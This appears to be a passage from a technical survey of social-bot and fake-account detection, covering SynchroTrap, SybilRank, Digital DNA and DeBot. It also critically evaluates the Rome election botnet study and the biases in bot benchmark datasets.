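SynchroTrap uses a form of single-linkage clustering. It links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and each connected set of accounts becomes a cluster. This is fast, but if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one cluster even if A and C have nothing in common. Facebook reduces the harm from such mistakes by cancelling only those actions that match at least one action of every other account in the cluster.

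The harder problem is the number of pairs, because Facebook's more than 600 million daily users form about 180 quadrillion of them. Two actions can match only if they involve the same object, so SynchroTrap compares only accounts that used the same address or acted on the same target that day. The work for each object grows with the square of its number of users, which is manageable for most objects because they have few users.

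A few IP addresses, however, each served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day, and processing the activity from just one could take a computer days. SynchroTrap therefore divides each address's activity by time. With a one-hour matching window, it uses two-hour slices that start every hour, so any two actions less than an hour apart share at least one slice. Actions at 14:10 and 14:40 share two, those starting at 13:00 and 14:00. To avoid counting such pairs twice, SynchroTrap ignores matches in which both actions fall in the second half of a slice.

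Each daily job saves the number of matches for every pair of users and the number of actions for every user. A weekly job adds up these counts and calculates the similarities without comparing the actions again. On 200 machines, the daily jobs took a few hours and the weekly ones took up to about 15 hours.

### Two million accounts in a month

Facebook used SynchroTrap on five functions. Cao and colleagues report what it found in August 2013:

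| Function | Object compared | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision | Accounts not found by other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook page likes | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 555,000 |
| Instagram follows | Account followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 523,000 |
| Facebook app installations | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | 164,000 |
| Facebook photo uploads | IP address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | 120,000 |
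| Facebook logins | IP address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 552,000 |

In total, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. To measure precision, Facebook's security team inspected random samples of the accounts by hand. Cao and colleagues don't give the sample sizes, so it is hard to know how reliable the three perfect scores are. The figures also apply only to clusters of at least 200 accounts. Facebook discarded smaller ones because, in its experience, almost all the users in the larger clusters were malicious.

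Nobody measured recall, because the total number of malicious accounts was unknown. The last column gives a partial substitute. About 88% of the accounts SynchroTrap caught had escaped Facebook's other detectors, and the share is nearly the same when app installations and photo uploads, which previously had no dedicated detector, are excluded. This is strong evidence that comparing accounts can catch what other methods miss. It is much weaker evidence that attackers had adapted, because many of the existing detectors looked for sudden changes in activity and may always have missed steady, coordinated campaigns.

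Attackers may have reacted to SynchroTrap. The number of accounts it caught each week through page likes and Instagram follows fell after the first month, then settled at around 100,000. Cao and colleagues suspect that attackers had run short of accounts or were holding them back. Both explanations are plausible, but without a comparison group, the drop could also reflect ordinary changes in demand.

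The two million accounts included real people's accounts as well as fake ones. Among the reviewed accounts that installed malicious apps, 28.6% were fake, malware had taken over 42.9%, attackers had gained control of 21.4% by tricking their owners, and the other 7.1% fell into none of these groups. All four percentages are whole fourteenths, so the breakdown may come from as few as 14 cases, but fake accounts were also a minority in CopyCatch's results. A detector that judges the whole profile could easily classify a hijacked account as human, because its owner may post normally while a program installs apps in the background.

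### What it would take to hide

An operator who knows about SynchroTrap can spread the accounts' actions over more time, more addresses or more targets. Cao and colleagues tried to show that this has a ceiling. If many accounts are to use one IP address without detection, they need different schedules. At the very least, no account's schedule can lie entirely inside another's. For a period with w time windows, a result known as Sperner's theorem limits the number of such schedules to

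w! / (⌊w/2⌋! × ⌈w/2⌉!)

where ⌊w/2⌋ and ⌈w/2⌉ are half of w rounded down and up. With four windows the limit is six accounts, each active in a different pair of windows. If an account can perform at most L actions per window, the total number of actions can't exceed the number of accounts times wL.

Cao and colleagues conclude that SynchroTrap limits the damage even when an attacker has unlimited accounts. Their mathematics is right, but the limit is far too high to matter in practice. A week contains 168 one-hour windows, for which the formula allows about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts on a single address. The true ceiling is lower, since SynchroTrap also penalises partial overlap, but calculating it is an unsolved problem. The economic argument better explains why evasion is difficult, because spreading out the work requires more accounts and machines or makes the seller miss deadlines.

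SynchroTrap can also miss accounts that act only in one short burst, because they may leave too few actions to compare. Facebook left those accounts to its older detectors, which were good at catching sudden activity.

### Friendships and unusual individuals

Other large-scale detectors of the period did not compare actions. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, 2012) presented SybilRank, which uses friendships. SybilRank starts by giving "trust" to known genuine accounts. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its friends. The method relies on the assumption that fake accounts have few friends among genuine accounts, so that little trust reaches them in the early rounds. SybilRank stops before the trust has spread evenly through the network, divides each account's trust by its number of friends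 and ranks the accounts by the result.

Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank at Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users, where 14 employees worked full time on finding fake accounts. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with about 5% of the accounts that other users had reported. A later system, *Integro*, produced a better ranking at Tuenti. It predicted which real users were likely to befriend fakes and gave those users' friendships less weight.

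Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on Facebook's friendship network and checked where it ranked the accounts that SynchroTrap had caught. Of those caught installing apps, 80% were in the lowest quarter of the ranking, but some of those that uploaded spam photos were near the top. The researchers think attackers chose well-connected accounts so that more friends would see the photos. Hijacked accounts come with real friendships, which breaks SybilRank's main assumption, but the operator still has to direct them at the same targets.

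Viswanath and colleagues took another approach and looked for individuals who behaved unlike most users. They described each Facebook user with a long list of numbers, such as the likes on each day over six months or the likes in each of 224 page categories. Principal component analysis then found a few patterns that, in combination, could reproduce most people's numbers fairly well. The detector rebuilds each user's numbers from the five strongest patterns and measures what is left over:

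xr = x − PPᵀx

Here x is the user's list of numbers, the columns of P are the five patterns, and xr is the part of x that those patterns don't capture. The detector flags the user if the squared length of xr is above a threshold. It is unsupervised, so it can learn the patterns from a random sample of unlabelled users, as long as most of them are normal. However, it judges each account separately.

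The detector flagged 66% of the misbehaving users in the test, but the rate varied widely by type of account. It caught 2,987 of the 3,254 accounts from paid services, but only 269 of 902 belonging to people who traded likes with one another and 171 of 1,040 that malware had compromised. The reported false positive rate of 0.3% is probably too low. Viswanath and colleagues got it by subtracting 3 points from an unadjusted rate of up to 3.3%, because Facebook estimated that about 3% of its users were fake or otherwise undesirable. But the normal users in the test were computer scientists and friends of the researchers, whom the researchers had chosen partly because such people seemed less likely to have compromised accounts.

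### Training a classifier on whole groups

SynchroTrap and CopyCatch use no labels because they treat sustained synchrony as suspicious in itself. Other teams grouped accounts by a looser criterion that many innocent accounts also met, then trained a classifier to separate bad groups from good ones.

*Detecting Social Spam Campaigns on Twitter* (Chu, Widjaja and Wang, 2012) grouped tweets by the web page they linked to. Zi Chu had also led the 2010 study of humans, cyborgs and bots. From 50 million tweets collected in early 2011, the researchers kept the 8 million with links. They opened every link in a browser to find the final page, since spammers often hide a page behind several redirects. This produced about 5.2 million "campaigns", averaging about 1.5 tweets each. The largest involved 7,350 accounts.

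A popular news story also draws thousands of tweets, so a campaign's size alone doesn't show that it is spam. The team labelled 744 spam campaigns and 580 legitimate ones and trained a random forest on features of the tweets, the accounts and the whole campaigns. In cross-validation, the classifier was 94.5% accurate, wrongly flagging 4.1% of the legitimate campaigns and missing 6.6% of the spam.

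The most informative feature was the number of accounts divided by the number of tweets, which by itself classified 85.6% of the campaigns correctly. The ratio averaged 0.86 in legitimate campaigns, where most people tweeted a link only once, and 0.45 in spam campaigns. Spammers evidently reused their accounts on Twitter as well, probably because accounts with real followers were scarce. The regularity of posting times was nearly as useful overall but missed 22.8% of the spam campaigns, some of which seemed to be posted by hand.

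The 94.5% comes with two reservations. Chu and colleagues left small campaigns out of the labelled set, and they based the labels partly on blacklisted links, repeated content and signs of automation, which the classifier also used. A spammer could also avoid the grouping by giving each account a different page to advertise.

Xiao, Freeman and Hwa (2015) applied the same two-step approach at LinkedIn in *Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks*. They grouped accounts that had registered from the same IP address on the same date, then used a classifier to check, for example, whether all the email addresses in a group followed one pattern of letters and digits, and whether all the names were rare. Such patterns can expose fifty new fake profiles from one source even if each has a believable name and employer. The classifier could check for them before the accounts had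 done anything, whereas SynchroTrap can only detect accounts after they act.

The LinkedIn classifier achieved an AUC of 0.98 on held-out data and 0.95 on data from outside the original sample. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious cluster scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. By the time of publication, the system had found more than 250,000 fake accounts.

### Small groups, real crowds and missing pairs

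All of these methods work best on large groups. SynchroTrap's minimum group size of 200 accounts means it could miss an operator with 150. When Beutel and colleagues planted artificial attacks in a test network, a single run of CopyCatch found nearly all the attackers in the larger groups but had trouble with groups that only just met its definition of suspicious. Repeated runs would find more, since each starts from different random points.

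Looser settings would catch smaller or less coordinated groups, but also more real people. Colleagues in one office may log in through the same IP address every morning, and fans of a band may all like its new page within an hour. SynchroTrap usually avoids flagging them because it looks for repeated overlap over a week or so and ignores small clusters. Its high precision suggests that this worked at Facebook's settings, but the company kept the thresholds secret, so other researchers can't tell how far they could be loosened before precision fell.

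Real people sometimes synchronise their actions deliberately. Viswanath and colleagues bought about 2,200 likes through websites where users earn credits by liking one another's pages, and the first likes arrived within a minute. The likes were misleading, but they came from real people using their own accounts. Comparing actions can show that such accounts are coordinated, but not whether software runs them. This limitation became more important when researchers began to study political campaigns.

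To keep the computation manageable, SynchroTrap compares only accounts that share a target or an IP address within a short time. It therefore can't detect two bots that run the same program at different hours on different targets. Finding those requires comparing the order of their actions, as Digital DNA later did. Outsiders could not easily copy Facebook's approach, because it relied partly on login IP addresses that only the platform could see.

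## The Rome election bots and the 2017 test of existing detectors

Researchers outside the platforms could still see who retweeted whom. In *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2016) used retweet data to describe almost 1,000 automated Twitter accounts that had promoted a losing candidate for mayor of Rome. A year later they tested whether Twitter, paid volunteers and published detectors could recognise these bots and others like them. The results became a standard argument for judging accounts in groups.

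### Convincing one at a time

Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) report in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* that the candidate had hired a marketing firm, which used the accounts to publicise his policies. They do not explain how they traced the accounts to the firm. Each profile had a stolen photo, sometimes of an attractive young woman, an invented biography and location, and thousands of followers and friends, most of them real people. The accounts tweeted a few times a day, mainly quotations from famous people, songs and YouTube videos, and dozens of real users replied to them.

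But whenever the candidate tweeted, all the bots retweeted him within a few minutes. The retweets spread his messages well beyond his followers and inflated his engagement figures. Someone reading a single profile would have seen a fairly ordinary user who liked a politician.

Both papers date the election to 2014, but Rome elected mayors in 2013 and 2016. The election was probably the one in 2013, which also fits the accounts' average creation year of 2012.

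The team found two more groups. One, with 3,457 accounts, spent months promoting Talnts, an app for hiring writers, photographers and other artists. Most of its tweets were harmless, but occasionally one named a real user and suggested buying the VIP version. The other, with 464 accounts, mixed ordinary tweets with links to products on Amazon. Cresci and colleagues call all three groups "social spambots", as opposed to "traditional spambots", which are less carefully designed to look human.

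The team collected every account that had retweeted the candidate, used the Talnts hashtag or posted the suspicious Amazon links. To label them, they compared each account with all the others by hand, looking for shared behaviour. They judged 94.5% of the hashtag users and 89.3% of the Amazon advertisers to be bots, but only half of the roughly 1,980 accounts that had retweeted the candidate.

### Which accounts Twitter removed

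The first test used Twitter's API to check, years later, what had happened to the accounts. The API returns different error codes for accounts that Twitter has suspended and accounts that their owners have deleted.

| Group | Accounts | Average creation year | Still on Twitter | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome retweeters | 994 | 2012 | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| Talnts promoters | 3,457 | 2014 | 96.1% | 3.8% |
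| Amazon advertisers | 467 | 2011 | 99.6% | 0% |
| Spammers from Yang and colleagues | 1,000 | 2009 | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| Bots posting scam links | 100 | 2014 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Purchased fake followers | 3,351 | 2012 | 25.4% | 73.5% |
| People | 3,474 | 2011 | 96.5% | 0.2% |

The social spambots survived on Twitter at about the same rate as human accounts. Twitter suspended the Rome bots about 27 times as often as the human accounts, but it left more than nine in ten of the bots running.

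The contrast with traditional bots is less clear. Most of the spammers in Yang and colleagues' dataset had survived too, so the difference depends mainly on the fake followers and 100 scam bots. In his 2020 survey, Cresci summarised the experiment by saying that platforms remove 5% of newer bots and 60% of older ones. The 60% figure is correct only if the older bots include the fake followers, which make up three-quarters of the total. Without them, Twitter had suspended 17% of the older bots, compared with about 4% of the newer ones.

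The labels "older" and "newer" are also misleading, because the scam bots were on average two years younger than the Rome bots. Crude and sophisticated bots evidently existed at the same time, and the experiment can't show that one kind replaced the other. Cresci dates the wave of humanlike bots to 2016 onwards, but the average creation years of these three groups range from 2011 to 2014.

Suspensions also depend on what a bot posts, not just on how well it imitates a person. A scam link breaks Twitter's rules and makes victims complain, while an account that retweets a politician may bother nobody.

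### What the crowd workers saw

For the second test, Cresci and colleagues hired Twitter users through CrowdFlower, a site for small paid tasks, and asked them to classify 4,428 accounts as spambots or genuine. At least three workers judged each account, and the majority decided. In all, 247 trusted workers from 42 countries gave 13,284 answers.

The workers correctly classified 92% of the people and 91% of the traditional bots, which in this test were accounts that repeatedly tweeted job offers. On the social spambots, their accuracy was only 24%, or 328 out of 1,393. This was worse than random guessing between the two labels, because the workers mostly took these accounts for people.

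The average hides a large difference between groups. Workers spotted about half of the Amazon bots but only 8% of the Rome bots.

Part of the gap between 91% and 24% comes from how the team chose its workers. Trusted workers had to answer more than 70% of the test questions correctly, and those questions included traditional spambots, genuine accounts and accounts that were no longer visible, but no social spambots. Cresci and colleagues see this as a strength because it shows that the workers could recognise a bot. That is reasonable, but it also means that the workers were selected for skill with only one of the two kinds of bot being compared. They were paid two cents per account, which gave them little incentive to read carefully.

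Cresci and colleagues were surprised that the workers seemed to agree less about the traditional bots, which they got right, than about the social ones, which they got wrong. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

P is the observed rate of agreement between workers, and Pe is the rate expected by chance, given how often they used each answer. Kappa was 0.007 for traditional bots, 0.186 for social bots and 0.410 for people. The low figure for traditional bots is probably a poor measure of how hard they were to classify. If workers answer "spambot" 90% of the time and "genuine" 10%, two of them will agree by chance in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. They could therefore agree on four accounts out of five and still have a kappa of about zero.

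### Five detectors on two botnets

For the third test, the team mixed the Rome bots and the Amazon bots separately with similar numbers of human accounts. They tried two supervised detectors that judge single accounts, BotOrNot (the public tool later renamed Botometer) and the classifier by Yang and colleagues, which the team rebuilt and trained on its original data.

The researchers also tried three unsupervised methods that compare accounts. Miller and colleagues' method clusters accounts by 126 features, 95 of them based on the text of tweets. Ahmed and Abulaish's method measures how similarly accounts use links, hashtags, mentions and retweets, builds a network from those similarities and looks for clusters in it. The third, the researchers' own Digital DNA, compares the sequences of actions that accounts take.

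| Detector | Rome bots caught | F1, Rome set | Amazon bots caught | F1, Amazon set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotOrNot | 20.8% | 0.288 | 95.0% | 0.761 |
| Yang and colleagues | 17.0% | 0.261 | 40.9% | 0.524 |
| Miller and colleagues | 35.8% | 0.435 | 30.6% | 0.370 |
| Ahmed and Abulaish, modified | 94.4% | 0.944 | 93.5% | 0.923 |
| Digital DNA | 97.2% | 0.977 | 85.8% | 0.923 |

Some of these scores are very poor, since a program that flagged every account in an evenly mixed set would have an F1 of 0.67. The counts that Cresci and colleagues published in 2016 show the failure more clearly. Yang's classifier flagged 169 of 991 Rome bots and 131 of 942 people, so it could barely tell them apart. Miller's method flagged a larger share of the people in the Amazon set than of the bots. It was handicapped by relying on text, because the bots filled their timelines with the same sort of quotations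 and retweets that real people post.

Ahmed and Abulaish's method also failed in its published form, putting bots and people into a single cluster. The testers tried other settings without success, then replaced the clustering algorithm, and the new version worked well. Its scores may be somewhat inflated, because the testers already knew which accounts were bots when they made the change.

The BotOrNot scores are not directly comparable with the rest. Accuracy is an average of recall and specificity (the share of people correctly left alone), weighted by the share of bots, p:

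accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × specificity

On the Rome set, BotOrNot's accuracy was 0.734, its recall 0.208 and its specificity 0.918. These figures are consistent only if about 26% of the accounts were bots, not half. With equal numbers of bots and genuine accounts, the same recall and specificity would give an F1 of about 0.32, which is still poor.

The correction matters much more for the Amazon set. The paper lists BotOrNot's accuracy there as 0.922, its recall as 0.950 and its specificity as 0.981. This is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity, so it can't be lower than both. All the other figures fit if the specificity was 0.918, as on the Rome set, so someone probably swapped two digits. In that case, only about 13% of the accounts were bots. With equal numbers of bots and genuine accounts, BotOrNot's F1 would be about 0.94, slightly higher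 than that of either successful group method. Digital DNA still had the advantage of wrongly flagging nobody in that set.

One of the two botnets therefore did not require a group method. The team left the Talnts bots, by far the largest of the three groups, out of this test. The Talnts bots averaged only about 124 tweets each, against roughly 1,600 for the Rome bots and 3,100 for the Amazon bots, so they might have been harder to detect with a method that compares long sequences of actions.

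### Did the test show that detectors need groups?

The Rome bots illustrate why Cresci and colleagues favour judging accounts in groups. Digital DNA caught 963 of them and wrongly flagged 18 people, while the two single-account detectors missed about four in five bots. This is strong evidence that the existing single-account detectors could not find this botnet, but weaker evidence that any possible single-account detector would fail.

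Both supervised detectors had been trained on other kinds of bots. Yang's training data consisted of accounts that spread malicious links and had been created, on average, in 2009. BotOrNot had been trained on a Texas A&M collection that Lee and Caverlee's group began gathering with decoys in December 2009. Either detector might have done better if its training data had included some political retweeters, but the team did not try this.

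The comparison also changes two things at once, because the single-account detectors were supervised and the group detectors were not. Supervised detectors can judge groups too, as Chu's work on spam campaigns had shown, but Cresci and colleagues conflate these two differences when they write that supervised methods are "intrinsically worse" than unsupervised ones if social spambots are hard to recognise one by one. A fairer test would have trained a single-account classifier on some of the new botnets and tried it on others.

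Comparing accounts was not enough either, since Miller's method and the original version of Ahmed and Abulaish's both did so and failed. The two successful methods relied more on what accounts did, such as retweeting or replying, than on what they wrote.

Digital DNA, the winning method, was the team's own, and they had developed it on the same bots. In the 2016 paper, Cresci and colleagues encoded each account's tweets in two ways, by type and by content. They found that type separated the Amazon bots from people much better, then used that encoding to detect the same bots. This gave Digital DNA an advantage over BotOrNot and Yang's classifier.

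The labels may also have favoured it, because it searches for similar timelines and the team had identified the bots by comparing timelines. An account that resembled many others was more likely to be labelled a bot. Any bot that behaved differently would probably have ended up among the unlabelled retweeters, where missing it would not lower a detector's score. The circularity is probably only partial, because it is hard to explain how hundreds of accounts could retweet one politician within minutes, every time, without automation or very tight organisation. But the 97% recall was measured on bots that already looked alike to the people who labelled them.

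The choice of human accounts also made the task easier. The team used people who had no connection to the campaign and tweeted in English, while the Rome bots tweeted largely in Italian. It left out the roughly 990 accounts that had retweeted the candidate but were not labeled bots. Many of these presumably belonged to real supporters, so they would have been the best test of whether a group detector mistakes enthusiastic supporters for bots.

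Somewhat more independent support comes from a method that Viswanath and other researchers published in 2015. It checks whether a crowd of accounts, such as everyone who retweeted a post, has an unusual mix of ages or follower counts. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler distance from a normal crowd:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log[P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the share of the suspicious crowd in each range x, such as accounts that joined in a given month, and Q(x) is the share of the normal crowd. The distance between P and Q is zero if they are identical. When Cresci and colleagues plotted join dates and follower counts, the human accounts spread across the whole range while the social spambots bunched together. This pattern is visible only in a group, and it does not depend on similar timelines. However, this comparison can show only that a crowd contains suspicious accounts, not identify them.

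Facebook was already running the group detectors CopyCatch and SynchroTrap by 2013, so the 2017 study can't have started the move to groups. It did give academics a public example of why such methods might be necessary, and labelled data that other teams could use.

Publishing the data also answers part of a harsher criticism. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* dismisses most of the field. Its two writers said in 2022 that they had yet to see "a single credible example of a malicious social bot", and they recommended ignoring any claim about bots that did not come with a list of accounts. The claim about the Rome bots meets that condition, and these bots seem a good candidate for a credible example.

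### The word "earthquake"

The published collection, known as cresci-2017, became one of the most widely used in bot research. A deep neural network later classified its accounts almost perfectly. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, showed that checking for a single word did nearly as well. They labelled an account human if it had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" and a bot otherwise, with 98% accuracy.

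The explanation is that Cresci's team took its human accounts from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who tweeted about an earthquake to ask for details. Those who answered counted as human. The 2017 paper cites the earlier project but describes these accounts as a random sample of people.

Hays and colleagues examined eleven collections in this way, using decision trees with at most four questions in a row. On all but one of the collections with a published accuracy to compare, the trees came within ten percentage points of the best. In TwiBot-20, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy. TwiBot-20's creators had started from well-known users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. In the collection that had trained BotOrNot, the date an account joined Twitter was highly informative, probably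 because the decoys had attracted mostly new accounts.

Such rules should fail on other collections, and Hays and colleagues found that more complex classifiers also failed. They trained random forests on all the collections but one and tested them on the one left out. The average of recall and specificity was usually between 0.52 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.84 on cresci-2017, but that collection shares accounts with some of the others.

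Hays and colleagues' finding covers the Rome bots, though not the 2017 test itself. The rule was tested on all 10,894 bots in the collection together, and the Rome bots make up about 9% of these. At 98% accuracy it made about 290 mistakes, so even if every mistake was a Rome bot, it caught roughly 70% of them. None of the five detectors in the 2017 test had trained on these human accounts, so none could have learned the earthquake shortcut. The finding mainly discredits the high scores of later classifiers that trained and tested on cresci-2017. It also confirms that the human accounts in the original test were an unusual sample.

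Within months, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2023) replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They accepted that the collections are "biased to a certain extent" but rejected most of the argument. They accused Hays and colleagues of information leakage, meaning that the rule used knowledge of how Cresci's team had collected the accounts, which a detector would not have in practice. This objection seems mistaken. Hays and colleagues gave the algorithm the words in the tweets, the algorithm picked out "earthquake", and they worked out the reason afterwards. The leak was in the data, and any classifier that uses the text of tweets could exploit it. Hays and colleagues had also stressed that they were not proposing their rules as useful detectors.

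Cresci and colleagues made a stronger point when they noted that Hays and colleagues had tested only supervised classifiers. A method that uses no labels can't learn a shortcut from them, so the results don't show that Digital DNA or other unsupervised group methods generalise badly. Cresci and colleagues also corrected a mistake about which project the human accounts came from, and added that other researchers had already shown that supervised detectors transfer poorly to new bots.

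The two teams disagree most about why the collections are so narrow. Hays and colleagues blame simple methods of collecting and labelling accounts. Cresci and colleagues answer that one operator's bots naturally resemble one another, so any collection built from a few botnets will have peculiarities. Hays and colleagues' data fit both explanations. A shallow decision tree could identify which of seven collections a spambot came from with 97% accuracy, which would happen if the botnets differed or if researchers had collected them differently. However, Cresci and colleagues' explanation can't account for the earthquake rule, because that peculiarity is in the human accounts.

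Cresci and colleagues also doubt that anyone could build a fully representative collection, since that would require a random sample of bots whose operators are trying to hide them. In a longer version of the reply, *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (*Social Science Computer Review*, 2025), they recommend that researchers publish their labelling criteria, test detectors on bots with different characteristics and check a sample of the results by hand. Hays and colleagues had asked for similar openness about labels, and hoped that the platforms would supply better data.

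## Digital DNA: finding bots by their shared sequences of actions

Digital DNA, which caught 97% of the Rome bots, compares accounts by the order of their actions. It doesn't use the time of each post or, in its main version, the content. Cresci and colleagues introduced the method in 2016, and *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) explained and tested it more fully. DeBot and RTbust, two detectors from the same period, look for shared timing instead. All three rely on the premise that people's behavior varies more than software's.

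### Turning accounts into strings

The first step is to write each account's timeline as a string of letters. In the version that worked best, A stands for an ordinary tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. An account that tweeted twice, replied once and then retweeted once becomes AACT. Twitter supplied at most 3,200 tweets per account, so no string is longer than 3,200 letters.

Other alphabets are possible, and on Facebook the letters could stand for comments, likes, shares and mentions. Cresci and colleagues also used an alphabet based on content, with letters for things such as links, hashtags and pictures. With this alphabet, the detector caught about as many Rome bots as before but wrongly flagged around 50 people instead of 18.

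### The common-substring curve

A substring is an unbroken stretch of a string. For every k from 2 to the number of accounts, the detector finds the longest substring that appears in at least k of the strings. The length of that substring is LCS[k], and plotting it against k gives the common-substring curve. The curve never rises as k increases, because a substring that appears in k strings also appears in any k − 1 of them.

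Take four accounts with eight actions each:

1. TCATTTCA
2. ACATTTCT
3. CCATTTAA
4. TACACTAC

| k | Longest substring in at least k strings | Accounts that share it | Length | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | CATTTC | 1, 2 | 6 | |
| 3 | CATTT | 1, 2, 3 | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | CA | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | −3 |

Adding the third account barely changes the length of the longest common substring, but adding the fourth shortens it sharply. The drop after k = 3 therefore marks the first three accounts as suspiciously similar.

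The same thing happens in a large group. If 500 bots run one program, they may share a long substring, so the curve stays high until k reaches about 500. A group of 501 must include another account, whose timeline is unlikely to contain the same substring, and the length falls sharply. When Cresci and colleagues plotted only genuine accounts, the curve fell quickly and stayed low, but 400 of the Rome bots shared a sequence of 774 consecutive actions. A slow, steady decline is harder to interpret because it shows no clear boundary between similar and dissimilar accounts.

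Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, reduce the curve to a single number, the area under it, so that they can compare whole groups:

area = Σ (LCS[k − 1] + LCS[k]) / 2, for k from 3 to the number of accounts

In the example this is 5.5 + 3.5 = 9. Four identical strings of eight letters would score 16.

### Choosing the cut-off

To find the steepest drop, the detector calculates the change at each step:

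LCS′[k] = LCS[k] − LCS[k − 1]

It first smooths the curve so that small fluctuations don't matter, then finds the most negative value. The accounts that share the substring just before that point are the suspected bots. In the set that mixed Rome bots with people, the split came at about 980 accounts, which shared a substring of about 400 actions. In the Amazon set, it came at about 400 accounts, which shared a substring of about 1,750 actions.

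The method requires no labels, but someone still has to judge the result, because every curve that isn't flat has a steepest drop, even if the crowd contains no bots. If a crowd contains several botnets, Cresci and colleagues suggest splitting it again at the next steepest drops, but in their main tests each crowd contained only one botnet and they made only one cut.

The supervised variant uses labels to choose the cut-off. Cresci and colleagues trained it on half the accounts, trying every point on their curve as a split and keeping the one with the highest Matthews coefficient. The substring length at that point became the threshold for the other half. On what seems to be the held-out half of the Amazon set, this variant missed 4 bots and wrongly flagged 8 people, while the unsupervised version missed 33 bots and wrongly flagged no one. A difference of a few accounts means little, because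 the two people who labelled the accounts agreed much less about the Amazon bots than about the Rome ones (a kappa of 0.35 against 0.82).

Cresci and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold learned on one botnet may also fail on another. The sequences of 400 and 1,750 actions suggest how much botnets can differ.

Bots made up half of both test sets, far more than in most groups of accounts. Cresci and colleagues therefore ran a further test on 5,000 accounts, of which between 1% and 10% were bots. The Matthews coefficient rose with the number of bots, so the method does worst where bots are rare. The test needed at least 4,500 genuine accounts, but the team had collected only 3,474, so they presumably used some more than once. Copies of the same account have identical strings of actions, which would have made bots harder to detect than they are in reality.

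### Why the computation stays linear

The detector uses a generalised suffix tree to avoid checking every possible group of accounts, which would be impractical because even 40 accounts can form about a trillion groups. A suffix is what remains of a string after removing zero or more letters from the front, so the suffixes of TCAT are TCAT, CAT, AT and T. Every substring is the beginning of some suffix.

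The tree stores the suffixes of all the strings and merges their shared beginnings. Each branching point represents a substring that occurs more than once. The program counts the different accounts below each branching point, and the longest substring with at least k accounts below it gives LCS[k]. In the example, three accounts lie below CATTT.

For strings with N letters in total, the tree has fewer than about 2N nodes, and standard algorithms can build it and do the counting in time proportional to N. Doubling the number of accounts or the length of their strings should therefore double the running time, and Cresci and colleagues found that it roughly did. The time needed to compare accounts in pairs, as SynchroTrap does, grows much faster.

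### How much does the order matter?

An operator could try to evade detection by shuffling the bots' actions. To test this, Cresci and colleagues randomly shuffled each bot's string 1,000 times. The shared substrings became shorter, but the bots' curves stayed well above the human one. They explain this by saying that each bot mostly does one kind of action, while people mix tweets, replies and retweets more evenly.

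Two accounts that mostly repeat the same action can share a long substring even if different people control them, because a string made up mostly of one letter contains long runs of that letter even in random order. If 90% of an account's 3,200 actions are ordinary tweets (A), in random order, its longest run of As will typically be about 55. With three equally common letters, the longest run of any one of them is only about seven.

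This weakens the case that detecting these bots required comparing accounts. A detector can measure how monotonous an account is from that account alone, so a single-account detector with this feature might have caught many of the same bots. Cresci and colleagues didn't try one. The order of actions does contribute something, since shuffling them shortened the shared substrings, but they report only the curves for the shuffled bots, not how many the detector would still have caught.

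People who never reply or retweet are also a problem, because their strings contain only As and match every other such string. It is unclear how common these people are. *Social Fingerprinting* describes people as dividing their actions almost evenly among tweets, replies and retweets, while *Better Safe Than Sorry* cites the same work as showing that people tweet more than they reply or retweet.

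### DeBot: accounts that post in step

Digital DNA can match two bots that run the same program in different weeks. DeBot, which a team at the University of New Mexico built, can match them only if they run at nearly the same time. It works in four steps, as Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen (2017), in *On-Demand Bot Detection and Archival System*, explain:

1. It collects tweets on trending topics.
2. A fast approximate comparison, known as hashing, discards accounts whose activity doesn't resemble anyone else's.
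3. It records everything the remaining accounts do for a few hours.
4. It calculates the correlation between their activity and reports the accounts that are highly correlated.

An ordinary correlation would miss many of these bots. If one bot always posts two seconds after another, their matching posts fall in different seconds and don't coincide in a second-by-second count. DeBot therefore "warps" time before comparing two accounts, stretching or compressing each series slightly so that posts a moment apart line up.

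Chavoshi, Hamooni and Mueen (2017), in *Temporal Patterns in Bot Activities*, argue that people can't stay synchronised for long. They calculate the probability of a false alarm as

p = 1 − (1 − qⁿ)(1 − 2qⁿ) … (1 − Nqⁿ)

Here n is the number of consecutive synchronised posts that two users make within an hour, q is the probability that a user acts after seeing another's action, and N is the number of active users, which they set at one billion. The formula resembles the one for the chance of two people in a room sharing a birthday. With q = 0.25, the highest value they consider, p is about 35% for 30 synchronised posts but less than one in a million for 40. They conclude that 40 synchronised posts in an hour are enough to call two accounts bots.

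The conclusion depends heavily on q. If q is 0.5, the formula implies that 40 matching posts are practically certain to occur by chance somewhere among a billion users. The formula also treats users as independent, but people who follow the same singer or join the same protest respond to the same posts, and may respond to nearly all of them for a few hours.

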